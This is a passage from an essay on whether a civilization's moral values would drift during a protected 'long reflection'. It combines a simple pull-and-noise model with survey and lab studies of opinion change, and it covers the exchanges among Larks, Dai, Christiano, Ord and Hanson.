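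Assadi considers the possibility that people's moral preferences would become nearly identical if everyone idealised them properly, that is, worked out what they would be under better conditions for judgment. Drift would then be fairly harmless as long as people eventually reflected well, because they could reach the same answer from almost any starting point. But he also allows that there may be many ways of idealising preferences, with different results, or that people who start with different values would end with different ones even if they used the same method. In that case, a generation that wants its own considered values to prevail has good reason to fear drift, though its descendants may have equally good reason to be glad it happened.

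If there are independent moral truths, they stay the same whatever people come to care about. A civilization that drifted away from them would lose something regardless of what any generation valued, even if none of its members could tell.

### Two targets

The pull-and-noise model makes it possible to compare an adaptive target with a correct one. Put the correct value at zero. Suppose that competition holds a society's value around a point 3 units away, with a variance of 1. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the correct value, is then

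3² + 1 = 10

Suppose competition stops when the value is 2 units from the correct one. Random changes with a standard deviation of σ = 1 per century continue, and nothing pulls the value back. The squared distance starts at 4 and grows by an average of 1 per century, so the expected squared distance after t centuries is 4 + t, which reaches 10 after six centuries.

Finally, suppose that reasons pull the value weakly toward the correct point, with k = 0.05 per century. The pull shrinks the original gap, and the variance grows toward σ²/(2k), which is 10. The error is

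4e^(−0.1t) + 10(1 − e^(−0.1t)) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1t)

This rises from 4 toward 10 but never reaches it:

| Centuries after competition stops | Error if competition had continued | Error with no anchor | Error with a weak pull toward the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 24 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 104 | just under 10 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the starting distance of 2 is luckily small. A society that left competition at a typical moment would start with an error of 10. Without an anchor, it would do worse than under competition from the beginning. A pull of 0.05 would keep its error at exactly 10, so that is the break-even strength. With k at 0.1, the error would eventually settle at 5. With k at 0.02, it would settle at 25, and even the society that started at a distance of 2 would do worse than under competition after a little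 over eight centuries.

The effect of the starting distance fades with time, so over a long reflection the dispute turns on two other numbers, assuming that the noise stays the same. One is the distance between the adaptive value and the correct one, which is 3 in the example. The other is the strength of the pull that reasons exert toward the correct value. The next table shows how they are related when competition itself pulls with a strength of 0.5:

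| Distance between adaptive and correct values | Error under competition | Pull toward the correct value needed to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 101 | 0.005 |

If adaptive values are also correct, reasons have to pull on values as strongly as competition did to keep them as close to the correct ones. If competition holds values 10 units away from the correct ones, a pull a hundred times weaker is enough. Examples like slavery and unconscious workers suggest that this distance can be large for some values. For others, such as keeping promises, it may be close to zero, so the answer could differ between values.

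Some pull toward the correct values is necessary even if competition is a very bad guide. With a distance of 10, unanchored values that started 2 units from the correct point would exceed competition's error of 101 after 97 centuries, just within MacAskill's ten thousand years. On the bleak version of realism that Street describes, reflection might pull values strongly toward consistency without pulling them toward the truth at all, so the relevant k would be zero however carefully people thought.

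A steady psychological push would mean that the pull from reasons has to be stronger. If the distance is again 3 and a liking for comfort pushes the value away from the correct point by 0.1 units per century, then with the pull from reasons, k, at 0.05, the value settles around a point 2 units from the correct one, and the error becomes 14. Under competition, the same push would move the value by only 0.2 units, leaving an error between 8.8 and 11.2, depending on its direction. To bring the reflecting society's error back down to 10, k would have to rise to about 0.065.

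## Do the values of secure societies wander, or do they follow arguments?

Surveys have recorded moral opinions in rich countries for about fifty years, and experimenters have watched new opinions form in the laboratory. Both provide some evidence of how strongly reasons influence the values of a safe society. The experiments suggest that luck and quirks of judgement can decide what people come to think, while the surveys show a much more orderly pattern.

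### Ten worlds and twenty issues

Political opinions are often correlated even when their subjects have little to do with each other. For example, an American's view of taxes is a fair predictor of their view of modern art. Deep principles might explain these correlations. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested whether the party lines on a new issue instead depend on who happens to speak first.

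Two online experiments, one with 2,271 participants and the other with 2,310, included equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In each, participants were randomly divided among ten separate "worlds" and asked for their opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. The design copies the song-market experiments, with political statements in place of songs.

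In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. In the other eight, the average gap between the parties was two to three times as large, but which party took which side varied. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between any two of these eight worlds, the parties swapped sides on an average of 49% of the issues, about what chance would produce. The party gap among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without this information was a weaker predictor, with a correlation that the article gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

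The second experiment was a game in which participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with a statement. They first had to pick the most plausible explanation for their party's position. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. The correlation with the first ten people fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. The researchers think the extra tasks drew attention away from what others had said and toward the content of the statements. If so, a few moments' thought was enough to make content matter more than luck, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes people would think carefully during a long reflection.

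The experiment measured the gap between the parties, which limits what it can show about a society's values. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support robot lawyers in one world, and the figures are reversed in another, chance has changed which party is more likely to support them, but half the population supports them in both worlds.

The participants also never met or argued, and the researchers had chosen issues on which few people had firm views. They told participants only which party was ahead, not by how much, because van de Rijt had reanalysed the song experiments and found that the worlds with social influence were gradually converging toward those without it. Each listener who ignored the rankings moved a good song up slightly, which slowly corrected the early luck. A few dissenters don't have this effect when people can see only which party leads. Macy and colleagues consider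 this setup realistic, since most people know which party favours a policy but not by what margin. They found no convergence, though they can't rule it out over a longer period.

Party lines sometimes move this way outside the laboratory. Macy and colleagues mention that when President Nixon introduced wage and price controls in 1971, ordinary Republicans quickly reversed their opinion of such controls. But the researchers don't claim that views on subjects like abortion are equally arbitrary, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape those views.

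### When a wrong becomes rare

People's moral standards can also shift without any influence from others. In one study from *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, volunteers would receive a plant that causes itching and be told that it relieves itching.

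At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half of the students, that share stayed the same, and their standards did not change. For the rest, the share gradually fell to about 4%, and as it fell, they began rejecting ambiguous proposals of a kind they had previously approved.

Levari and colleagues had found the same effect in simpler tasks. When blue dots became rare, students called more of the purple ones blue, and when threatening faces became rare, they saw more of the neutral ones as threatening. The effect persisted in the dot studies even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who managed it best. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

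A society that gets rid of its worst cruelties is in a similar position to the students whose unethical proposals disappeared. Suppose acts are spread evenly over a severity scale from 0 to 100, and people repeatedly condemn the worst tenth of what they see and then stop doing it. They first condemn everything above 90. The worst tenth of what remains lies above 81, so that becomes the new limit. After ten rounds the limit is about 35, and after twenty it is about 12. Standards have moved a long way in one direction without anyone arguing for any of the steps.

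This example treats standards as entirely relative, but the students' standards were only partly so. Most real institutions are also less flexible than the students were, because a written law against assault keeps its wording even if assaults become rare. Rarity also doesn't always widen a concept. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the finding with a large body of research on visual search, in which people become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare.

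Levari and colleagues take no position on whether wider moral concepts are good or bad, and their results can't settle the question. If a student approved the itching plant early on and rejected a similar proposal later, at least one of those decisions was probably wrong, but it might have been the first. Deceiving volunteers about a rash may look harmless only to someone who has just read much nastier proposals. The later decision could then be the better one, and safety would have improved the student's moral judgment. Still, the students changed their standards because of the other proposals they had seen, not for any reason that applied to the proposal itself, and they would presumably have changed them back if the nasty proposals had returned.

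### Arguments that reach everyone

Over decades, moral opinion in real societies has changed far more predictably than the experiments might suggest. The moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling developed at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, attributes this to the arguments available to each side. It assumes that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, which concern what happens to individuals, matter to almost everyone. It also assumes that arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, which concern the group and its rules, matter to the people it calls moral conservatives but not to moral liberals.

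Suppose a liberal and a conservative argue about gay marriage. Arguments for it appeal mainly to fairness and liberty, which could persuade either of them, while arguments against it appeal mainly to purity and authority, which could persuade only the conservative. Liberals therefore move toward acceptance over time. Conservatives are equally open to both kinds of argument, but they follow because they hear more arguments for gay marriage as acceptance spreads among liberals. In this theory, acceptance has an "argument advantage", meaning that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support opposition.

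Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give one equation for liberals and another for conservatives. Weighting these by the size of each group and adding them produces a simple formula for the whole population:

Δm = e × q × a × l × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of people who hold the favoured opinion, and Δm is its change in one time step. The proportion of liberals is q, and l is the share of liberals who hold the opinion. The size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1, is a, and e is the chance that a person hears someone else's argument in that step and is willing to be swayed. If half the population is liberal, half of each group holds the opinion, a is 0.5 and e is 0.1 per year, support rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Halving either a or q would halve that rate.

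As long as a is above zero and some liberals hold the opinion, it spreads until everyone holds it. A bigger advantage only makes it spread faster. This would make sense for a question with a clear answer. But if the arguments were nearly balanced, careful people would remain in doubt rather than all end up on the same side, as they do in the model.

### Fifty years of opinion

Strimling and his colleagues tested the theory in 2019 on American surveys covering 74 moral issues between 1972 and 2016, as Nautilus describes. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives gay rights as an example of opinion moving quickly because only one side could appeal to fairness. Euthanasia has powerful arguments on both sides, and opinion on it moved more slowly. In a later test on 35 policies, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*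 found a correlation of 0.79 between a policy's argument advantage and the trend in its support.

The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using two large international survey programmes that began in the 1980s. To measure argument advantage, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of an issue, including the side they disagreed with. Americans and Greeks gave almost identical answers. In the preregistered analyses, argument advantage correlated with opinion change at 0.87 across ten issues and at 0.54 across another fifteen, though the second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.83). Across all 33 issues the correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in opinion change. Opinion also moved faster in societies with more moral liberals, by the researchers'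 measure, as the formula predicts.

Strimling and colleagues also measured which side the arguments from loyalty, authority and purity supported, and opinion moved away from that side, with a correlation of −0.65. Because the two correlations are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, it is hard to tell from survey trends whether people were moving toward fairness or caring less about authority and purity, as they might if religion declined for some unrelated reason.

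Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, compared the theory directly with a model in which opinion has no direction. If changes are random and equally likely to go either way, the best forecast is that each opinion will stay where it is. The second model continued each opinion's past trend, and the third predicted the trend from argument advantage. The researchers used all three to "forecast" American opinion on 63 issues in 2018 from earlier data. The table gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points:

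| Starting year | No direction | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 2014 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| 2012 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2010 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |

Over eight years, the argument model had a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the model without direction, so its squared error was less than half as large. Its advantage was much smaller over two years, because random events and sampling errors are large compared with the steady movement in that time. Drift in the strict sense describes these opinions poorly, though it fits the popularity of baby names fairly well.

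One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers measured the arguments after 2010, when some of the change had already happened, and people might think of more fairness arguments for whichever side has been winning. This bias is less likely because respondents who agreed with an opinion gave essentially the same ratings as those who disagreed. The researchers also published forecasts for 102 opinions up to 2030, which they made before the 2020 survey results came out. These forecasts are a better test because nobody could have adjusted the ratings to fit the results.

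The theory also predicts which opinions will be more popular among liberals than among conservatives. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) call the earlier evidence for this extremely accurate in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* So the sides in a long-running moral dispute seem less arbitrary than the party lines in Macy and colleagues' experiments. Early luck may decide who supports a policy that nobody has thought about, but it may matter less once people have argued about the policy for thirty years.

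### Norms that cost something

Many of the opinions that moved fastest favor letting people live as they like, which arguments from fairness and liberty support. But a secure population might accept the same changes merely because it was becoming more comfortable and less willing to put up with rules. Norms that place demands on the people who hold them are a better test of the two explanations. The table shows selected results from the 2025 study. Its last column, taken from the analysis of all available data, gives the factor by which the odds of holding each opinion changed in ten years. The odds are the number of people who hold the opinion divided by the number who do not.

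| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.79 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.43 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.70 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.78 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | × 1.40 |
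| Parents should do their best for their children even at their own expense | −0.08 | × 1.17 |
| People should take care of themselves before helping others | −0.15 | × 1.08 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.15 |

The theory fails most clearly on immigrants' rights. Fairness arguments strongly favour these rights, yet support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this happened because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the economic and social consequences, which the theory leaves out. If so, people gave less weight to a fairness argument when they began to worry about the consequences of acting on it. The growing acceptance of keeping found money and of looking after oneself first also fits a liking for comfort better than it fits the arguments.

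Comfort does not explain every change either. People became less tolerant of adultery and more inclined to think that parents should make sacrifices for their children. Neither explanation predicts that more people would accept beating children, as happened across the 35 societies with data on that question. The surveys cover different countries and years for different issues, and some of these changes are small, but they suggest that more than one force was at work and that arguments succeeded most easily where agreeing with them required little of most people.

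### Does safety open people's minds?

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel attribute the same trends to wealth and security. Inglehart argues that people who grow up worrying about food and safety value order and obedience, while those who grow up secure care more about self-expression and individual rights. Welzel uses the term "emancipative values" for values that put the individual's freedom above the group's demands, and he thinks they encourage democracy in turn.

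Surveys broadly support the link. *Emancipating Sexuality* uses data from 81 to 93 societies to explain differences in these values, and finds that they kept rising into the 2011–2014 survey wave. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings from 2000–2003 with recent ones in up to 26 societies, and finds a similar trend in norms about ordinary behaviour.

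It is less clear whether wealth or emancipative values came first. In an analysis of 49 nations described in *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found that increases in wealth predicted increases in these values, and that the values predicted increases in wealth. He filled gaps in the early data by extrapolating each nation's later trend backwards, so the exact order of events is uncertain for some countries. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* sets out the theory that values changed first, and that economies could not develop until reason and humanism had displaced ethnocentrism and strong religious customs.

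If security does cause the change, this could be good or bad news for a protected reflection period. Hanson's account of a return to forager habits predicts much the same trends, and treats them as a loss of discipline. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell instead hold that an inclusive morality, one that extends serious concern to outsiders, needs safe conditions. People in a village that expects a raid every autumn would risk their lives by being generous to strangers. Once the raids stop, they can consider what they owe to strangers without that risk. On this view, danger had been preventing people from acting on reasons they could already partly see, and a civilization without rivals would be an unusually good place to do ethics.

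Both views can explain why the safe village opens its gate. To choose between them, we would want to know whether the villagers also help strangers in ways that are safe but inconvenient, such as sharing the good pasture. The fall in support for immigrants' rights is slight evidence that they might not, at least when many strangers arrive at once.

People may also follow arguments while their security determines which arguments they respond to. In the formula, q is the proportion of people who respond only to arguments from harm, fairness and liberty. Strimling and colleagues note research linking a stable and secure childhood to greater reliance on these arguments. If security raised q from a third to two-thirds, opinion would move about twice as fast in the direction the arguments favour.

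### Moving apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries had moved further apart on 27 of 40 values between 1981 and 2022. They used surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries and measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread rose by 141% for acceptance of homosexuality, 61% for acceptance of euthanasia, and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. If people everywhere were being persuaded by the same arguments, one might expect societies to have become more alike.

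Australia and Pakistan diverged by moving in opposite directions. Between their first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. More often, one group of countries changed while others did not. Emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and were stable in Asia and Africa. Countries in the same region became more alike.

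Independent random drift would also make societies diverge, but it would do so on every kind of value, with no tendency to separate rich Western countries from the rest. The observed divergence was concentrated on emancipative values. The fact that societies diverged counts against Hanson's claim that the world has lost most of its cultural variety, at least for the general public, though he might answer that the surveys do not single out the elites he has in mind.

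The divergence is easier to reconcile with the moral argument theory than it first appears. When Strimling and colleagues divided their societies into two random groups, the same opinions tended to rise or fall in both, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 depending on the division. Societies can move in the same direction and still separate if they move at different speeds. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two societies accept some practice. In the fast society the odds of acceptance double every decade, and in the slow one they grow by a fifth:

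| Years | Acceptance in the fast society | Acceptance in the slow society | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| 40 | 80% | 34% | 46 |
| 60 | 94% | 43% | 51 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 61% | 39 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 91% | 9 |

A researcher who observed these societies for only the first forty years would see their values diverge sharply, but after two centuries they would nearly agree. Jackson and Medvedev found that, for the seven values that diverged most, the gaps grew mainly in the earlier surveys and then levelled off. The gaps would level off near the peak in the table, but also if the regions had settled into lastingly different values. The stability of opinion in Asia and Africa, and Pakistan's movement toward obedience, fit lasting differences better.

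Restrictions on speech might explain some of the slow movement. Strimling told Nautilus, in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?*, that the process can't work unless people discuss the issue. If so, the remaining differences are weak evidence of what people would think after hearing both sides. MacAskill would treat a failure to converge as a sign that there may be no moral truth, but that inference is reasonable only if everyone has been free to argue.

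### From a steady direction to good reasons

Some evidence suggests that discussion itself changes minds. Eriksson and colleagues analysed two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents, and found that liberals who discussed politics more often held more liberal moral opinions. The difference was larger on issues with a bigger argument advantage. Conservatives' opinions varied little with how often they discussed politics. If people who followed politics had simply learned their own side's positions, conservatives who discussed it often should have been more conservative. But the surveys can't show that discussion caused the liberals' opinions, since people with strong opinions may also talk more.

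In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested persuasion directly by giving 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Strimling and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty are generally more persuasive, especially to liberals, but they describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed.

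Even if arguments do move opinion, they need not move it toward the truth. The formula for Δm does not depend on whether an argument's premises are true or its conclusion follows. If everyone in a society responded to arguments from authority and purity, and only some people responded to arguments from harm and fairness, the same equations would predict a steady shift toward obedience and chastity. Members of that society would probably call the change progress, surveys would show a clear trend, and forecasters would predict it accurately.

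A defender of the long reflection could say that this comparison is unfair to the arguments that have been winning. An argument has to start from something people all accept if it is to persuade those with very different outlooks, and good arguments between people who disagree normally do this anyway. Conservatives care about purity and authority as well as fairness, so a conservative who accepts an argument from fairness has weighed it against considerations that liberals ignore. Her agreement therefore counts for more than the agreement of people who were already convinced.

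But a process that favors arguments with broad appeal also discards moral truths that only some people recognize. Suppose that the living owe something to the dead, but only half the population feels this. Arguments for keeping promises to the dead will appeal to that half, while arguments for spending money on the living instead will appeal to everyone. Belief in the duty will slowly disappear, although nobody has shown that it was mistaken. If loyalty, authority or purity is among the correct values, the process that Strimling and colleagues describe would tend to remove it.

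Speakers also choose their arguments to suit their listeners. In a study described in PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*, Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people debating women's bodily autonomy often used arguments about harm strategically rather than sincerely. Such arguments can still be sound, but if people start with a conclusion and then look for a harm that supports it, the popularity of harm arguments is better evidence of what persuades an audience than of why anyone holds the view.

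Hard times might help distinguish the explanations. If safety alone produces emancipative values, those values should weaken when people become poorer or more frightened. If people condemn minor wrongs because serious ones have become rare, they should tolerate minor wrongs more when serious ones return. In the argument model, a fall in the number of liberals slows the movement of opinion but never reverses it. If people are responding to the content of reasons, their opinions should change when someone refutes a factual claim on which an argument depends, however safe or frightened they are. Researchers could test this last prediction now by persuading people with an argument about harm, showing them that the harm does not occur, and checking months later whether they have changed their minds back.

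The recorded changes are fast enough that it matters which explanation is right. If opinions kept changing at the average rate for abortion in the 2025 study, an opinion would go from 1% support to 99% in about 380 years. At the rate for homosexuality, it would take about 145 years. A civilization that reflected for ten thousand years would therefore settle many such questions in the first few centuries. If comfort or the tastes of the audience had determined the direction of change, its members would agree on the wrong answers for the remaining time.

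## Would a long reflection drift?

The societies in those surveys were safe by historical standards, but they still traded, grew and kept armies. A long reflection would relax these pressures further and for much longer. Several writers think moral inquiry would then go wrong, though they disagree about how.

### Ideas that never meet a test

A writer known as Larks treats ideas as memes, which compete for believers much as genes compete for descendants. Some ideas spread because they help people survive and raise children, and some because people examine them and find them convincing. Others spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, help believers claim resources for one another, or stigmatize anyone who disagrees. In a long reflection with little or no war, a cap on population and no new worlds to settle, helping people survive would matter much less to an idea's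 spread. Larks accepts that people would still choose some ideas deliberately, and that this would do some good, but fears that the less rational advantages would matter more.

The reason for this fear is that practical work corrects errors in thinking. Hunters who hold too many false beliefs stop catching anything, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. One objection is that such failures test beliefs about facts, and nobody can infer what is right from what works. Larks replies that some moral truths may depend on facts, such as what happens to people when they gain their freedom. Larks thinks a stronger reply is that solving physical problems teaches people to follow a chain of logic and listen to new arguments, habits they can then use in ethics. Even philosophers who have never built anything benefit, because engineers raise the status of logical thinking.

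This second reply works only against a reflection in which people gave up practical work. A civilization that spent ten thousand years on ethics would still have to grow food and keep its power stations running, and its bridges would still fall if engineers miscalculated. It would lose the penalty that a whole society suffers for bad norms, but it isn't clear that anyone ever learned logic from that penalty.

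Larks's historical examples are impressions. Japan closed itself to most of the world for two centuries and, as far as Larks knows, made no great advances in that time. Larks also thinks that certain left-wing ideas became more firmly established in universities than in businesses, because companies bear the consequences of their mistakes while academics depend on the good opinion of their colleagues. Nobody measured the ideas or how established they became, and the difference could also arise because universities and businesses attract different people.

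Larks makes a better point about the rules that might protect a reflection. MacAskill would discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in power, but Larks replies that much bad thinking involves no lies. A rule against lying would not stop a researcher from rerunning an analysis until it gives the expected answer, or from dropping a line of thought because she might lose friends over the conclusion. When everybody avoids a moral argument, there is also no visible damage to reveal the mistake, like the crack that eventually appears in a bridge after an engineer's error.

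In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker describes a similar blind spot that more time would not cure. Aristotle defended slavery while living in a society that depended on it, and the philosophers of a long reflection might defend their own society just as blindly. Stocker imagines a civilization that could reach its safe state only by creating and destroying trillions of AI minds. Its philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those minds didn't matter, and each later generation would inherit both the benefits and the motive. In the pull-and-noise model, this motive would be a steady push in one direction, which is more dangerous over a long period than random error.

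### Moral argument in a static economy

Larks also worries about what would happen if the economy stopped growing. Growth lets most people become better off without taking from anyone else. Without it, one group can gain only if another loses, so people put their effort into politics instead of production. Moral appeals are useful in that struggle. People who need to show that their group deserves a larger share start with that conclusion and look for principles to support it, and the principles that make good propaganda win.

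Larks admits that the long reflection may not require a ban on growth and says the criticism is aimed at the reading in which it does. Ord has since rejected that reading, saying in his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed stopping all new technology.

This only postpones the problem, because a civilization confined to one solar system can't grow forever. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 400 million times larger in a thousand years and about 10^86 times larger in ten thousand. The solar system contains only about 10^57 atoms. People can get more value from the same matter by using it more cleverly, but surely not enough to sustain that growth. Growth would have to slow almost to nothing early in a ten-thousand-year reflection, whatever policy people chose.

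Larks would prefer humanity to reflect while it grows and spreads through space, but expansion would not keep growth going either. Since nothing travels faster than light, the resources settlers can reach grow at most with the cube of time. Between the 5,000th and 10,000th years of expansion, they would grow by a factor of eight at most, or about 0.04% a year. Any civilization that lasts long enough will have a nearly static economy. If stagnation corrupts moral argument, that is a reason to do the important thinking early rather than to prefer settlement to reflection.

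History gives some reason to doubt that stagnation has this effect. On Hanson's figures, the world economy around 1700 took about a thousand years to double. Most of the three thousand years of moral progress that Ord cites therefore took place in economies that hardly grew from one generation to the next. People in those economies fought over shares, often with moral slogans, but some moral views improved anyway. However, rivalry between societies was much stronger then, so the record doesn't show what happens when both growth and rivalry are missing.

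### Did rivalry teach people how to think?

Dai worries about the standards by which people judge arguments. In an exchange with Christiano, he asked whether human deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. He said that today's intellectual norms came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to live as well as their rivals. If hardly anyone knows how to reason well without that pressure, the norms might decay once it stops.

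Dai suggested that the decay could happen because beliefs, like clothes, partly serve to show other people what kind of person one is. These include beliefs about which experts to trust and what counts as a good argument, so such standards could change as clothing styles do, without getting any better. In the past, some groups happened to adopt effective standards, and competition spread them. Without competition, standards would keep changing, but nothing would favour the good ones. New technology can also upset standards without anyone intending it, and he thinks cable news and social media have done so.

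If he is right, the damage would be worse than ordinary drift, because how strongly reasons influence values depends on how well people reason. In the earlier example, a reflecting civilization did better than a competing one only if reasons influenced its values strongly enough. If its standards of argument decayed, that influence could weaken until the civilization did worse than it would under competition. Its members would have no reliable way to notice, since they would be using the decayed standards to check.

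Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for lasting backsliding of this kind. He said that threats of violence or insecure property played an essential part in many of the cases where a society's thinking went badly wrong, and that a secure and prosperous civilization would have neither. He guessed that Dai might expect backsliding to be worse in such a civilization if, for example, communist China had recovered only because its policies failed in practice, but he saw little evidence for that either. He regarded the disagreement as one of degree, ranging from the optimistic view that a few people reason badly and competition usefully weeds them out to the pessimistic view that nearly everyone reasons badly and progress is impossible without competition.

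Dai agreed that he had no direct evidence of permanent backsliding, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. He pointed instead to present-day examples. He had seen people in local politics judge arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and people close to him had become certain that hacked voting machines had decided an American presidential election. These are one man's impressions, from both sides of American politics, and they don't show that reasoning is worse than it was in 1950. If they did, they would count against competition as well as safety, since the United States has powerful rivals that evidently failed to prevent the decline.

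Dai thought that humanity would lose more than half of its potential value because people deliberate badly, for instance by falling for a bad idea and then having AI systems make it permanent. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, competition protects about 5% of the total value, which is 25,000 times the loss that Ord's figures imply from waiting ten thousand years. Giving up competition would still be worthwhile if the damage it does to values loses more than that 5%, but neither Dai nor Christiano estimated that damage.

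The gap between 20% and more than 50% may partly reflect different assumptions about time. Christiano's main concern among the easy failures is that people will make a mistaken view permanent before they have recovered from it. As an example, suppose a sound civilization has a 5% chance in each generation of falling into a serious moral error, while a mistaken one has a 20% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of making its error permanent. The chance that it has locked in an error is about 9% after 50 generations, or 1,250 years, and about 54% after 400 generations. The same rates can therefore support a moderate estimate for a short reflection and an alarming one for a long reflection. Dai asked what made Christiano so sure that almost everyone would eventually "snap out of" bad ideas. In this example, raising the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% per generation lowers the chance of permanent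 error after 400 generations to about 30%.

### Where Ord and Dai part

Ord answers such fears with the historical record. He points out that humanity improved its morals over three thousand years even though the people with the freedom and ability to think about ethics were often few and cut off from one another. A secure civilization could have billions of such people in constant contact. That should speed up the discovery of good arguments, but it could also let mistakes spread more easily than they did when thinkers in Greece, India and China worked separately.

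Dai's main hope rests on the same record, but he says that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress. If nobody knows why, nobody can be sure that a long reflection would preserve the cause. One reader of his post saw no mystery, because machines had made slaves less useful to the rich and cameras had made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. The reader considered the improvement shallow, citing the treatment of animals. On this account, morals improve when decency requires little sacrifice. That improvement might continue in a rich and secure civilization, but it would be little evidence that its people were reasoning well.

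Ord's reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, which Dai posted in July 2026, showed that the two agreed on more than Dai had expected. Both want the process to happen before anyone builds artificial superintelligence. Ord thinks humanity doesn't have to take that risk and could use narrower tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software, to help it think. He also wants people to use the time to learn what science allows a civilization to achieve and the drawbacks of each route, whereas Dai's list concerns human abilities. The list did not fully convince Ord, who wasn't sure, for example, how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy.

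Ord and Dai disagreed about the order of events. Ord would deal with current dangers and build good defences against new ones before starting to reflect. Dai believes that humanity can become secure only when the correction is largely complete. People with their present flaws might adopt a way of thinking that leads to the wrong outcome, or end the process early out of overconfidence, and he counts both as existential risks. Ord conceded that removing all the traps first and reflecting afterwards was a simplification. He expects the remaining traps to take effect slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them as they go.

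A slow trap gives people more time but is harder to see. In the earlier example, a liking for comfort pushes a value by 0.1 units per century, while random changes of about 1 unit per century move it in both directions. After t centuries, the push has moved the value by 0.1t, and chance has typically moved it by √t. The push is twice as large as the typical random movement only after 400 centuries, so someone who watched the value alone would need about 40,000 years to be reasonably confident that the movement was not chance. Ord's expectation is more plausible if people can also study the causes of their opinions directly, as the experimenters did with the ethics boards.

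### A pause that nobody ends

In 2021, Hanson objected that a long reflection could prevent irreversible change only by preventing nearly all change. Many small choices are correlated. People build suburbs because they have cars and buy cars because they live in suburbs, and within a few decades the changes are so broad that they would be enormously expensive to reverse. Stopping such changes for centuries would take far more coordination than stopping a few specific dangers like nuclear war, and he thought this would amount to world government. People who grew up under it would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, possibly forever.

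Stocker reaches a similar conclusion by considering how attractive the project would be. He asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it really could do philosophy together for ten thousand years.

Ord calls Hanson's target a straw man, since Ord's version would let ordinary changes continue, such as the spread of suburbs. This seems a fair answer to the charge of a static regime, but it doesn't answer the other criticism. If small changes continue and nobody supervises where they lead, culture can drift in all the ways Hanson now fears. If a government supervises them closely enough to prevent that, Hanson's 2021 description begins to fit, so Ord's version has to accept some drift to stay free.

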